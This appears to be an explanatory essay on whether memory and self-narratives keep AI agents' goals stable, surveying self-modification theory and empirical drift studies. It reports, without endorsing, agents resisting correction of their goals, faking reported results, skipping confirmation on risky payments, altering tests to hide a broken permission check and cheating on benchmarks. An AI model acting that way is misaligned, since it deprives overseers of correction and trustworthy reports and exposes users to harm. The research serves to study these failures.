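| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy | Has no preference about rewriting itself, so may do so harmfully |
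| Realistic | Its present goals | Its later policy | Makes only harmless changes |

A realistic agent rates an action by the expected value of *u*(next result) + γ × *V*(successor), where *V*(successor) is the total utility of everything its rewritten successor will do, judged by the agent's present utility function.

In one example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves, and a bug lets it type a command that makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent enters the command. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, this gives it the highest possible total, 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, without winning a game. It reasons like someone who joins Agar's pod people because they seem contented. A realistic agent foresees that its successor would have no reason to win. It judges that outcome by its present goal of winning, so it doesn't enter the command.

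The main theorem covers realistic agents. If such an agent's first policy is the best one by its first utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose the best actions by that function. The proof shows that at each step, if the agent has chosen well so far, any successor policy that would choose badly after some possible observation has a lower expected score than the current policy, because the agent gives every possible observation some chance of occurring. An agent that always takes the best action will therefore reject that successor. The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs and scores do not depend directly on how it has rewritten itself.

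All three agents remember everything, since their policies take the whole history into account, yet two of them can lose their goals. So in this model, perfect memory isn't enough to keep an agent's goals stable, which depends on how the agent judges its future. The theorem doesn't cover agents with amnesia. But an agent that forgot its past could still compare possible successors by its present goals, although forgetting useful facts would make its predictions worse.

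A realistic agent can still go wrong in other ways. The chess player might alter the program to report wins that never happened, because the theorem covers changes to the agent's goals but not to its observations. A mind whose goal was a low reading on the flood gauge could break the gauge. If the designers made a mistake in the first utility function, the agent will also resist their attempts to correct it. Designers may be able to avoid this resistance by using the kind of goals described in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which give an agent no incentive to preserve them against updates sent through a designated channel.

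### Ten upgrades in a row

Bostrom expects many agents to seek greater intelligence as well as stable goals, because intelligence helps with almost anything. These aims can conflict. Suppose an agent, judging by its present goals, scores a safe upgrade at 300 and a stronger one at 500 if those goals survive and 0 if they don't. If the goals have a 70% chance of surviving, the stronger upgrade scores 0.7 × 500 = 350 on average, so the agent should take it. But if it makes the same choice ten times, the chance that its original goals survive is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%.

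Whether a far-sighted agent would refuse the gamble depends on what the scores cover. If each score covers only the period until the next upgrade, and lost goals never return, an agent that gambles now also risks every later period.

| Plan for ten upgrades | Average total score |
|---|---|
| Always take the safe upgrade | 3,000 |
| Always take the stronger upgrade | About 1,134 |
| Play safe nine times, then take the stronger upgrade | 3,050 |

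The last plan is the best available, because by the tenth upgrade the agent has no later periods to lose. If the upgrades never end, it should keep refusing as long as it values each period more than about 36% as much as the one before.

But looking ahead doesn't always favour caution. Suppose only the final result matters, and each stronger upgrade multiplies what the agent can achieve by five-thirds compared with a safe one. Ten stronger upgrades would multiply it by about 165. A 3% chance of that is worth about 4.7 times the safe result, so an agent that maximised its expected score would take all ten gambles, even though it would almost certainly lose its goals along the way. An agent that wanted to save as many towns as possible might reason this way. The mind with one town has less to gain, because it can't do better than keep that town dry.

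The agent also has to estimate the 70%, and a record of its past could help. If it had expected its priorities to survive each earlier upgrade but found from its notes that they often hadn't, it should lower its estimate. It should also check for losses that a score might not reflect. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes work by Wang and colleagues on self-modifications that improve an agent's expected performance but weaken its ability to learn from later correction.

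### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt's theorem applies to agents that always choose the best action. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined agents whose choices can fall short of the best by a small amount ε. They showed that after *t* steps of possible self-modification, such an agent could be losing as much as ε ÷ γ^(*t* − 1), where γ is its discount factor. The loss is capped at everything the agent could have achieved by its original goals.

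The loss can grow because an agent that discounts the future gives little weight to a distant disaster. With γ at 0.9, a loss 44 steps away counts for less than 1% of the same loss today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 1% might accept a rewrite that ruins everything from that point on. By the formula, this agent could lose everything by step 45, and a more patient agent, with γ at 0.99 and the same tolerance, could do so by step 460.

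Tětek and colleagues found that some other flaws are less dangerous. If an agent always chooses the action it judges best but has slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discounting, the damage does not grow over time. Their figures describe the worst case, in which the agent can rewrite itself in any way and nobody outside can correct it. Real agents might do much better, but Everitt's theorem can't guarantee it.

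An agent whose goals are replaced by mistake will protect the new goals for the same reason it protected the old ones. If a faulty upgrade leaves the mind devoted to astronomy, the next version will reject changes that would restore its concern for the town, because they would take time away from astronomy. Velleman's loop between story and action has the same weakness.

### Trusting a smarter successor

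An agent that wants to be certain about its successor faces a logical problem. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that approve building very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose the mind opens a floodgate only after proving that doing so won't harm the town, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same policy. It can't check each of the successor's future decisions in advance, so it needs a general argument that they will be safe. The argument is that the successor will act only when it has proved an action safe, and that whatever it proves is true. Because the successor reasons by the same rules as the mind, the mind would have to trust everything its own rules can prove in order to accept this argument.

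A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that a mind can't safely trust all its own proofs in advance. If a sufficiently powerful proof system can prove that a statement is true provided the system can prove it, then the system can already prove the statement itself. A mind that trusted all its own proofs could therefore prove anything, including that a disastrous action was safe. A mind can trust a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation has to be weaker than the last.

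*Problems of Self-reference in Self-improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that simple attempts to solve this problem fail. Some agents cannot justify even obviously safe rewrites, and others can put off an important task forever. For example, the mind might leave the levee for its successor to repair, and the successor might leave it for the next one, each correctly following a faulty argument that someone will eventually do the work. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around Löb's theorem, but they say the underlying puzzles are only partially addressed.

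An agent that relies on strong evidence instead of proof avoids the theorem, but it still needs to be very confident in each upgrade. To have a 90% chance of keeping its values through twenty upgrades, it needs each one to have about a 99.5% chance of preserving them. Its life story could provide some evidence, such as a record of nineteen earlier versions whose successors all went on protecting the town. But even if each upgrade had only a 90% chance of preserving its values, nineteen successes in a row would happen about 14% of the time. The twentieth successor would also be more capable than any the agent had tested.

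### Goals that no longer fit the world

An agent can also learn something that makes its goal hard to interpret. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature and understands temperature as the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things in an agent's model of the world. The agent still cares about temperature, but it has to work out what its goal now means before it can pursue it.

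De Blanc proposes translating the goal by matching the old model to the new one. In a simple test, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it believes has four places, then discovers that there are five. A computer searches for the match that lets each model best predict what happens in the other. In the best result from ten runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the new middle place was about equally likely to be the old second or third place. The agent should therefore still stand at the right end.

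The translation is less clear for other goals. By de Blanc's figures, an agent that wanted to stand in the second place in the old model would give full value to the second place in the new model and about half to the middle place. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models, such as a model of a town.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give exact conditions that guarantee that a concept translates between two models that make the same predictions about some part of the world. Each piece of that part must be enough on its own to reveal the concept's value, and once an observer knows that value, one piece must give no further information about another. Temperature meets both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. Any region of the gas reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of one region give no information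 about those of a distant one. Any other model that fully explains how the regions are related must contain enough information to recover the temperature.

De Blanc's agent may therefore be able to keep its goal. The town is a harder case, because someone looking at one street may be able to tell which town it belongs to but not whether the whole town is thriving. Wentworth and Lorell's proof guarantees a translation only for concepts that meet its conditions. Other concepts may still translate, and Wentworth and Lorell point to evidence that people and AI systems often arrive at similar ones. But even a perfect translation wouldn't make a later mind care about the town.

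### Could a record of past decisions help?

Many goals are vague even before a mind upgrades itself. Bostrom thinks people often let their values drift because they don't know precisely what those values are. "Protect the town" doesn't settle whether to save the buildings or the residents when the mind can't save both, or whether to move people who refuse to leave. A life story could fill such gaps by recording how the mind decided earlier cases and why. If it once flooded an empty factory to save a street of houses, and wrote that the people mattered more than the property, a later version would know more about what it had been trying to protect.

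The reasons for an agent's decisions matter as much as the decisions, as de Blanc's corridor shows. In a corridor with four places, the right end is also three steps from the left end, so a complete record of where the agent stood would fit both descriptions equally well. Once the corridor turns out to have five places, the two descriptions refer to different places. A note that reads "I stand here to guard the door at the end" would settle which one the agent should choose.

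The record would often need the same translation as the goal, because the mind wrote it using its old concepts. Perrier (2026) gives a formal argument for expecting this in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*. Suppose a mind describes itself using the same tests it uses to tell things apart, and an upgrade changes those tests. If the mind describes itself and then upgrades the description, the result will generally differ from the description it would write after upgrading. The argument has exceptions, including minds whose self-descriptions refer to things through fixed outside pointers.

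Still, translating many cases together could be easier than translating one short instruction. A later version could check whether each possible meaning of "the town" explained the old decisions, and reject meanings that made most of them look senseless. Original recordings would help too, since footage of a flood doesn't depend on how the mind understood "town" at the time. De Blanc's method likewise assumes that the agent's senses stay the same while its model of the world changes, and doesn't address what to do when an upgrade replaces those senses.

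The record could also mislead. People often give sincere but false explanations of their choices, and a mind might have done the same in its notes. A later version that preferred astronomy could choose whichever translation of its goal left its nights free for observing. The mind therefore has reason to settle the translation while it still cares about the town. It could perhaps do this by upgrading only its model of the world at first, then working out what its goal now means before changing anything else.

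## Do language model agents with lasting memory hold their values better?

Researchers can remove a language model agent's stored memory without changing its weights, so they can compare the same agent with and without its history. Most existing studies measured a persona, an assigned goal or a habit instead of values. A persona can include values, and an assigned goal works much like a value while the agent pursues it, but an agent may drop either without any change in what its training disposes it to protect.

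### Adding memory to a simulated person

*Elder-Sim* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated older people and the health workers who care for them. Each character's prompt contained a biography and a target score for each of the Big Five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. One sample profile describes a 72-year-old retired teacher, widowed and living alone, who worries a lot and distrusts modern technology.

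The researchers then built up the characters in stages, keeping each addition. They first added a memory that stored recent conversation and a database of dated events, facts and summaries of past sessions. They then added a structured model of beliefs, taken from cognitive behavioural therapy. It connects a character's history to core beliefs such as "I am helpless", to rules that follow from them, such as expecting rejection after asking for help, and to habits of coping. When something happens to the character, this structure shapes its thoughts, feelings and behaviour. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned a language model, changing its weights by training it further on 19,717 examples based on a survey of ageing in China.

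Six characters each responded to ten situations, such as a family quarrel or a move into assisted living, five times per version. The researchers scored the responses for personality. Internal consistency measures how well different signs of the same trait agree, and repeat reliability measures how similar the scores are from one run to the next. Both have a maximum of 1.

| Version | Internal consistency | Repeat reliability | Characters correctly told apart |
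|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.702 | 0.856 | 83.3% |
| Memory added | 0.706 | 0.871 | 88.9% |
| Belief model added | 0.892 | 0.924 | 94.4% |
| Fine-tuning added | 0.940 | 0.958 | 97.2% |

Memory alone raised internal consistency by 0.004, a difference that chance could easily produce. It made the characters somewhat easier to tell apart, perhaps because each could mention its own past. The belief model had a much larger effect. Wang and colleagues think that a consistent character needs both a record of what happened to it and a stable link between those events and its reactions. For example, a simulated widower might remember his hospital stay perfectly but describe it calmly in one run and with terror in the next.

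The researchers never tested the belief model without the memory, so a list of beliefs alone might have worked equally well. The scores also describe personality rather than values. A high score shows that a character behaved consistently, but not what it would have held on to under pressure, because nothing in the test was designed to change the characters.

*We Are What We Remember* (2026) reports a similar advantage for memories that include an interpretation. Its system, MindMem, turns shared experiences into descriptions of the current state of the character, the user and their relationship, and links each description to the experiences behind it. In tests based on month-long conversations with real users, characters with MindMem made natural use of the shared past 59% of the time, 24 percentage points more than with the best rival memory system. They even did better than characters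 given exactly the memory they needed. Interpreted memories seem to influence behaviour more than stored facts do, but this test did not measure whether characters still cared about the same things.

### Companions over many conversations

People who talk to an AI companion for months may expect it to remember them and to stay the same character. In *Best Friends, Not Forever*, Venkit and colleagues (2026) tested both expectations in 2,008 artificial conversations, using 27 personas, four models and three memory settings. Each persona included the companion's role, boundaries, values and style, so values were only part of what they tested. They used a 102-item questionnaire and ratings of individual replies to measure how well each companion kept its persona, and 110 multiple-choice questions to test its understanding of how the relationship had developed.

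On average, the companions answered 44.4% of the questions about the relationship correctly. On questions about the user's state, they scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. No combination of model and memory setting reliably preserved either the persona or the shared history. The questionnaire results also didn't match the companions' behaviour in conversation, much as stated values differ from the values that guide behaviour.

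These results are weak evidence about the effect of an intact history, because the companions didn't have one. The results do show that giving an agent a memory store does not guarantee autobiographical continuity. Testing whether continuity protects a persona would require agents that can recall their past.

Using a long memory well is hard, even in real relationships. *RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,218 messages between ten people and an AI companion. In a random sample, only 3.4% of the people's messages depended on something from earlier in the relationship, and the relevant message was typically more than 2,000 messages back. When the researchers labelled old messages "memories" instead of "earlier messages", models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even when nothing called for it. An agent may therefore give a record too much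 weight just because it is labelled a memory.

### Losing a persona with the whole conversation in view

Agents can also lose a persona without forgetting anything. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, had pairs of chatbots with assigned personas talk to each other, and found significant drift within eight rounds. They attribute some of the drift to language models giving a smaller share of their attention to the opening instructions as a conversation grows.

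In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) ran conversations of more than 100 rounds with seven models. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The persona instructions and the entire conversation always fitted within the amount of text the model could read at once, but the models' knowledge of the character, their style and their ability to stay in character still declined. They declined faster when users asked for practical help, such as a travel plan, than when users interviewed the character about itself.

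The models' personality scores moved away from those of the characters and towards those of the same models with no persona. By the end, a model playing Lestat had a long record in its context of speaking as him, but it still returned to the default character that training had built into its weights.

Losing the persona did not always mean losing values. The personas at first made the models more willing to go along with harmful requests, but as the personas faded, the models refused such requests about as often as they did without a persona. This drift restored the agent's values if they are the ones it got from training, but eroded them if they are the ones in its instructions, and an experiment on persona stability can't determine which set belongs to the agent.

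Long conversations can also move a model away from its default character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes work by Lu and colleagues, who found a pattern in models' internal activity that tracks how far they have moved from their usual assistant persona. Models drifted most when users were emotionally vulnerable or when the conversation was about the model's own nature.

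### Reminders

A reminder of the persona can work better than a long memory. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examined agents that keep running between conversations. When the software restated the persona instruction on every turn, the persona failed in none of 20 sessions. The presence of the instruction affected how often the persona failed, but the number of repeated exchanges, from 1 to 15, did not.

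Conversation history sometimes had the same effect. In another 20 sessions, the researchers removed the instruction right after a conversation full of the persona, and none of these sessions failed either. But agents that returned to acting in character did not necessarily describe themselves as that character again.

In *AI YOU Town* (2026), agents whose software periodically updated a "memory anchor" stayed closer to their personas on every measure than agents that had their original persona instructions and the full conversation. In a 100-turn game of Werewolf, where players accuse and try to persuade one another, updating the anchor reduced drift in personality traits for three of four models. For GPT-4o-mini, drift fell from 0.036 to 0.008. Both groups had access to their past, so the benefit probably came from bringing the important parts back to the agent's attention, not from having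 a history.

The content of a reminder may matter less than it seems, however. *ContextEcho* (2026) interrupted long programming sessions with a short exchange that reminded the model it was an AI assistant and showed it an example of the required format. The model then followed the format 8.1 percentage points more often on new tasks with strict formats. A similar exchange that didn't mention the persona worked just as well, so the improvement didn't depend on reminding the model of its identity.

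### Trading stocks under pressure

Goals are closer to values than personas are, because they determine what an agent pursues when it has to choose. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of investments at a fictional firm. Each agent's instructions gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. The agent then received news articles and messages from stakeholders in favour of the other goal, but no orders to change goals.

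The researchers measured drift by comparing each agent's spending under pressure with its spending in a run without pressure. Suppose an agent put 80% of its available money into stocks that served its goal in the run without pressure, but only 60% under pressure. Its drift score was then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift, and 1 is the maximum.

All four models, which date from 2024, drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents meant to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those meant to minimise emissions. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift considerably. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read.

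In another version, an agent had to pursue the opposite goal for a while to serve its own. For example, it might maximise profit until the fund was large enough, then switch to cutting emissions. The longer this phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. Some kept buying the wrong stocks, and others failed to sell those they already held. Similarly, a mind that takes up astronomy to predict floods might keep studying the stars when it should be responding to a flood.

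The agents had their original instructions and a complete record of what they had done since. Arike and colleagues found signs that the agents copied the patterns in this record more as it grew. The record therefore seems to have made them less likely to pursue their original goals, because most of it showed them doing something else. But the agents had only just received these goals, and values trained into the weights might be harder to change.

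### Inheriting another agent's drift

Newer models resist such pressure much better when they start with a clean history. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the stock-trading experiment with several newer models. Apart from minor fluctuations, none drifted over 30 rounds of trading, though the older GPT-4o-mini still did. The researchers then had each newer model take over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 rounds, and presented the older model's actions to the newer model as its own history.

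Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the pressure on their own, now continued the drift. Models that reason at length before acting did better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version with a long temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 did. The other models usually recognised the correct goal and invested new money to meet it, but kept the stocks they had inherited.

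This comparison nearly isolates the effect of a history, since the model, goal and kind of pressure were the same with and without it. The inherited record passed on the new goal. It had less influence in a simulated emergency room, where nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. Menon and colleagues suspect this was because sorting patients is simpler than managing investments.

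The emergency room example also shows why keeping a goal is different from keeping a value. The agents were told to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and critically ill patients dying in the queue put pressure on them to abandon that goal. An agent that scored zero for drift had followed its instructions while people with more urgent needs waited, whereas its own values might have led it to drift.

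A further experiment gave models their own history instead of another agent's. Each model spent 15 rounds maximising profit, and then the researchers changed its instructions to minimise emissions instead. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, though a version of Sonnet that reasoned first usually switched. The messages in the second phase also contained arguments for profit, so the history may not fully explain why some models failed to switch.

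This is one of the few results in which a history may have protected the original goal. If so, it worked by making the agents continue what they had been doing, which is also why other models continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. A long record of guarding the town might help a mind resist a sudden change in its priorities, but a record of starting to neglect the levee might lead it to neglect the levee further, even if it was still instructed to protect the town.

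### Notes to a future self

Many agents keep a record of their past by writing notes for later sessions. Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, a newsletter article from early 2026, tested whether such notes pass on attitudes. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had to summarise a technical document as members of a small team. Half had their work accepted quickly, while the other half had a manager who rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining why.

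Across 3,680 sessions, the agents that did the repetitive work expressed slightly less faith in the system they worked under. For example, they agreed more strongly that society needs radical restructuring. The shift was about 2 to 5% of a seven-point scale. Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and labour unions. Unequal pay and rude managers made little difference.

In a follow-up with 320 sessions, each agent wrote a short note for a future instance of itself that would work somewhere else. New agents then read these notes and did the easy version of the job. On average, those that read notes from the repetitive work still showed the shifted attitudes, although nobody had mistreated them. The notes rarely mentioned politics and mostly described what the work had been like. In one, Gemini 3 Pro told the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice".

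An agent without notes would have started again from its model's usual attitudes, so in this case forgetting would have preserved them better than remembering. The evidence covers only stated attitudes, and the researchers had not yet tested whether the agents would work less hard or treat anyone differently. Some agents also wrote as if they knew they were in a study. They may have been playing the kind of worker who would have had those experiences, in which case the notes passed on a role without changing the values the model acts on.

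### Harmless sessions, careless agents

*The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents did after remembering ordinary, well-meant requests. It tested five Claude models and GPT-5.6 with and without memory. In one experiment, an agent did a minor programming chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file, and asked the user to confirm. The user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote a note about this. In a new session with the note loaded, the agent then received a task with much higher stakes, such as sending a $1.2 million payment run to an account nobody had verified.

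Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With their notes as memory, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81% of cases and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task. The notes came only from programming tasks, but they affected decisions about everyday life just as much.

Other notes had similar effects. After users had asked for kindness at a painful time, agents judged those users' work too generously. After users had complained that uncritical feedback had harmed them, agents found faults that weren't there. In another experiment, agents correctly updated software tests that were out of date. They were then given correct tests that failed because a safeguard was broken, such as a permission check that gave strangers an administrator's powers. Many changed those tests too, which hid the problem. The agents also cheated more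 on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions.

| What the agent did | Model | Without memory | With its own notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the user's weaker poem | Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 55% |
| Found flaws in sound arguments | Opus 4.7 | about 1% | 60% |
| Hid a broken safeguard | Sonnet 5 | 3% | 82% |
| Cheated on impossible tasks | Opus 4.8 | 29% | 74% |
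| Cheated on impossible tasks | Fable 5 | 18% | 19% |

Some of the unsafe actions stemmed from how the agents wrote their notes. One agent recorded permission to skip a single confirmation as "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions." Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than what the user had actually said. In other cases, the agent read too much into an accurate memory. When agents received the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of cases.

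The agents' own notes usually did more harm than the transcripts. Sonnet 5 hid broken safeguards 82% of the time with its notes but less than 1% of the time with transcripts of the same sessions. A note resembles a short self-narrative, since the agent records what an experience meant and leaves out most of what happened. In *Elder-Sim*, an explicit interpretation of the past made characters more consistent. Interpretation had just as strong an influence in the agents' notes, but there it turned a single request into a general rule.

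These experiments measured habits and caution, so the agents' values may not have changed. An agent that skips a confirmation might still want to serve its user but wrongly believe that the user never wants questions. That would be a change in belief, like the upgraded mind's discovery about the levee, except that the new belief is false. This explanation works less well for the agents that also skipped safety checks they could have run without bothering anyone, because an agent that cared as much as before about avoiding harm would have had no reason to skip those.

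Whichever explanation is right, the memories carried new conduct forward and did not protect the agents' initial caution. They also contained no reason to be cautious, so Liang and colleagues did not test whether a record of earlier careful decisions would have helped. Greater ability did not reliably prevent these changes. On ImpossibleBench, the newer Sonnet and Opus models cheated more with memory than the older ones did. Fable 5, the strongest model tested, barely changed on that benchmark, but after reading notes from users who wanted tougher criticism, it claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments. Without memory, no model did so more than 4% of the time.

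More precise notes should prevent some of these mistakes. If a note records that the user waived confirmation for deleting one outdated file, an agent that follows it exactly will still ask before sending a payment. But transcripts already contain all of these details, and agents with transcripts still overreached. To avoid that, they would also have to check whether the new situation resembles the one they remember.

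## What happens when an agent can rewrite its own self-description?

An agent's notes cover earlier sessions, but it reads its self-description file every time it runs, so that file is the closest thing it has to a working life story. A person can say they have become patient and still lose their temper that day. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) argues that an agent may have no such gap between description and conduct. If someone changes "careful" to "decisive" in its file, the agent may be decisive from its next reply onwards, which is why Tallam compares the file to a constitution.

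Velleman's robot went to the library partly because it had said it would. A self-description file influences behavior in a similar but more direct way, because the software gives it to the model as an instruction. But the file is incomplete as a life story because, like D.B.'s knowledge of his own traits, it covers character but not events. The events are in stored memory, so the agent's full life story, if it has one, is divided between the file and that memory.

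### Five layers that can change

Tallam divides an agent into five layers, which differ in how easily people can notice a change and undo it.

| Layer | How visible a change is | What people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities | Only through behaviour | Test the model from outside |
| Later training, which shapes its conduct | Only through behaviour | Run safety tests |
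| Self-description | Very | Compare versions, approve or restore them |
| Stored memory | Partly | Read it and review what the agent treats as important |
| Changes to the weights during use | Barely | Save earlier versions and test behaviour |

To estimate how hard each layer is to supervise, Tallam multiplies how often it changes by how strongly it affects later behaviour and by how hard it is to reverse, then divides by how visible the changes are, plus 0.05 to avoid dividing by zero. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The self-description changes constantly but is easy to see and restore, so it scores 1.00 × 0.50 × 0.05 ÷ 1.05, or about 0.02. Memory scores 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.65 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.61. Tallam chose these values to illustrate the argument and did not measure them, so the scores are not evidence about any real agent.

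The layers also affect one another. If someone edits the upgraded mind's file to say that it acts fast, the mind may focus more on occasions when speed helped and save more of them to memory. Those memories will remain even if its neighbours later restore the old file. Tallam calls this the ratchet problem, because the longer people wait to undo an edit, the less of its effect they undo.

### Restoring the file

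Tallam tested this with an agent based on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Its original self-description told it to be careful, thorough, and open about what it didn't know. Tallam replaced this with a description of a concise, decisive agent that used few caveats. The agent then received messages from users who wanted that style. One said their team hated long analysis, and another said they rewarded people who moved quickly. The agent decided whether to store each exchange. Tallam then restored the original description but left the memories in place.

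The agent then gave advice on five risky situations with missing information. In one, a security patch might fix a serious weakness but might also break an important customer's system. In another, an odd-looking payment fell just below the amount that would trigger a manual check. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Description and memories | Decisive style | Preference for action | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
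|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, no memories | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Decisive, with memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Careful again, with memories | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The changed description and the memories together raised the score for decisive style from 2.0 to 7.0, a shift of 5.0 points. After Tallam restored the description, the score was 5.4, still 3.4 points above where it began, so about 68% of the shift remained. *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025) proposes a recovery score that measures how much of the way back an agent gets after a correction. By that measure, the agent recovered the other 32%.

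By the same calculation, a similar share of the shift in preference for action remained (65%), but 94% remained for thoroughness and for awareness of uncertainty. The agent's fit with its own description fell from 7.0 to 3.6 because its file described a careful agent but its advice was often hasty, a problem that nobody could have found by reading the file alone.

Tallam presents the experiment as preliminary. It used one small model and five tasks that Tallam wrote, and a language model scored the answers. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with the judge scoring one answer per task. If so, changing the score of one restored answer by one point would move the 68% figure by four percentage points. Both versions with the decisive description also scored 7, the top of the scale, so the memories could not have raised that score further.

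### What the memories were asking for

A more serious problem is that the experiment had no control agent that had the careful description and the same memories but had never received the decisive description. The memories were of users asking for speed, so they were far from neutral. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents became careless after remembering ordinary requests, although nobody had edited their self-descriptions.

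If Tallam had run the missing comparison and the unedited agent had also scored 5.4 for decisive style, the temporary edit would have had no lasting effect, and the restored agent would have been giving its users what they had asked for. If the unedited agent had scored 3.0 instead, the other 2.4 points would probably have come from the edit, perhaps because a decisive agent stored more of the requests or worded them more strongly. Tallam's ratchet requires a result like the second one.

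Restoring the careful self-description lowered the score from 7.0 to 5.4, but this was not enough to undo the change while the memories remained. A self-description can therefore move an agent back towards its earlier conduct, though in this case a handful of remembered requests had a stronger effect. Decisiveness is also a way of working, and an agent might change how it works without caring any less about the people it advises.

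### Twenty-five agents in a desert

Tallam edited the agent's file from outside, but in *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) let agents do the editing themselves. The researchers placed 25 characters, all run by Claude Haiku 4.5, in a simulated desert where each lost water every turn and died when it ran out. The characters ranged from a teacher searching for her scattered pupils to a poisoner for hire. Each turn, a character could take one action, such as moving, trading, talking or attacking.

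Every agent had two copies of a profile listing its values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. One copy never changed. The agent could rewrite the other, but only after it had stored enough memories that it rated as important. It then saw both copies and some of those memories, and decided whether to revise. Each agent could therefore compare itself with its first version instead of its latest one. A mind would need this comparison to notice the combined effect of many small upgrades.

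The pilot study had nine runs of up to 300 turns, with three levels of water loss. The agents added 111 moral boundaries, and the largest group, 27 (24%), concerned self-deception. Drusa, a cult leader who exploits her followers' devotion, added "I will not use spiritual language to mask the will to power." Hale, a trader who profits from other people's thirst, revised his profile five times in one run without completing a trade, and ended by describing himself as "capable of self-deception".

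The original characters seem likely to have endorsed some of these additions. Sela, the teacher, resolved to stop calling her fear caution, which should make her better at finding her pupils. Drusa's new rule is harder to reconcile with her first profile, which allowed her to lie about what her followers would sacrifice for the faith. Keeping the rule would reduce her power over them, so the original Drusa would probably have objected.

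### Why a new rule is not new conduct

Ng and colleagues measured edits to a text and do not infer that any of these agents behaved differently. They point out that an agent's self-description, its behaviour and the model's underlying preferences can differ from one another. The simulated desert did not enforce the boundaries, so an agent could adopt a rule on one turn and break it on the next. The software recorded every action, but the researchers have yet to test whether a revision predicts what an agent does afterwards, inside the simulation or outside it.

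Simple counts of new boundaries can also overstate moral improvement. In one run with the lowest water loss, the seven most ruthless characters together added nine more boundaries than they dropped. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest by content, the net gain in rules that protected other people was one.

The most important missing control is a group of agents with no assigned character. Claude Haiku's training already encourages honesty and concern for others, and a desert survival story may prompt familiar moral language. If agents without characters wrote just as many warnings against self-deception, the model and the setting would explain the warnings without anything that happened to Drusa or Hale. The researchers also want to try a version with plentiful water, and one in which agents reflect without seeing their original profile. Showing an agent two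 versions of itself and asking whether it has changed may suggest to the agent that it should have changed.

The figure of 27 out of 111 also depends on a category, self-deception, that the researchers chose after reading the results, and nobody has independently repeated the sorting. Agents had to live long enough to reflect, and Hale died too early in six of his nine runs, so the revisions come disproportionately from characters that survived.

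Most agents left their profiles alone when they had little time. In a second study of 40 turns, the researchers varied how much importance an agent's memories had to carry before it could reflect. Five of 25 agents revised their profiles at the lowest threshold, two at the middle threshold and one at the highest. Developers can evidently make an agent rewrite itself less often by giving it fewer chances. But eight revisions are too few to show whether this affects what the agent writes.

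### Models that edit their own principles

Developers also write longer documents that set out the principles a whole model should follow. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, treats these documents as the point of greatest leverage in alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Editing a self-description file can change an agent's behaviour in its next session, whereas editing a document used in training changes the model only when developers retrain it.

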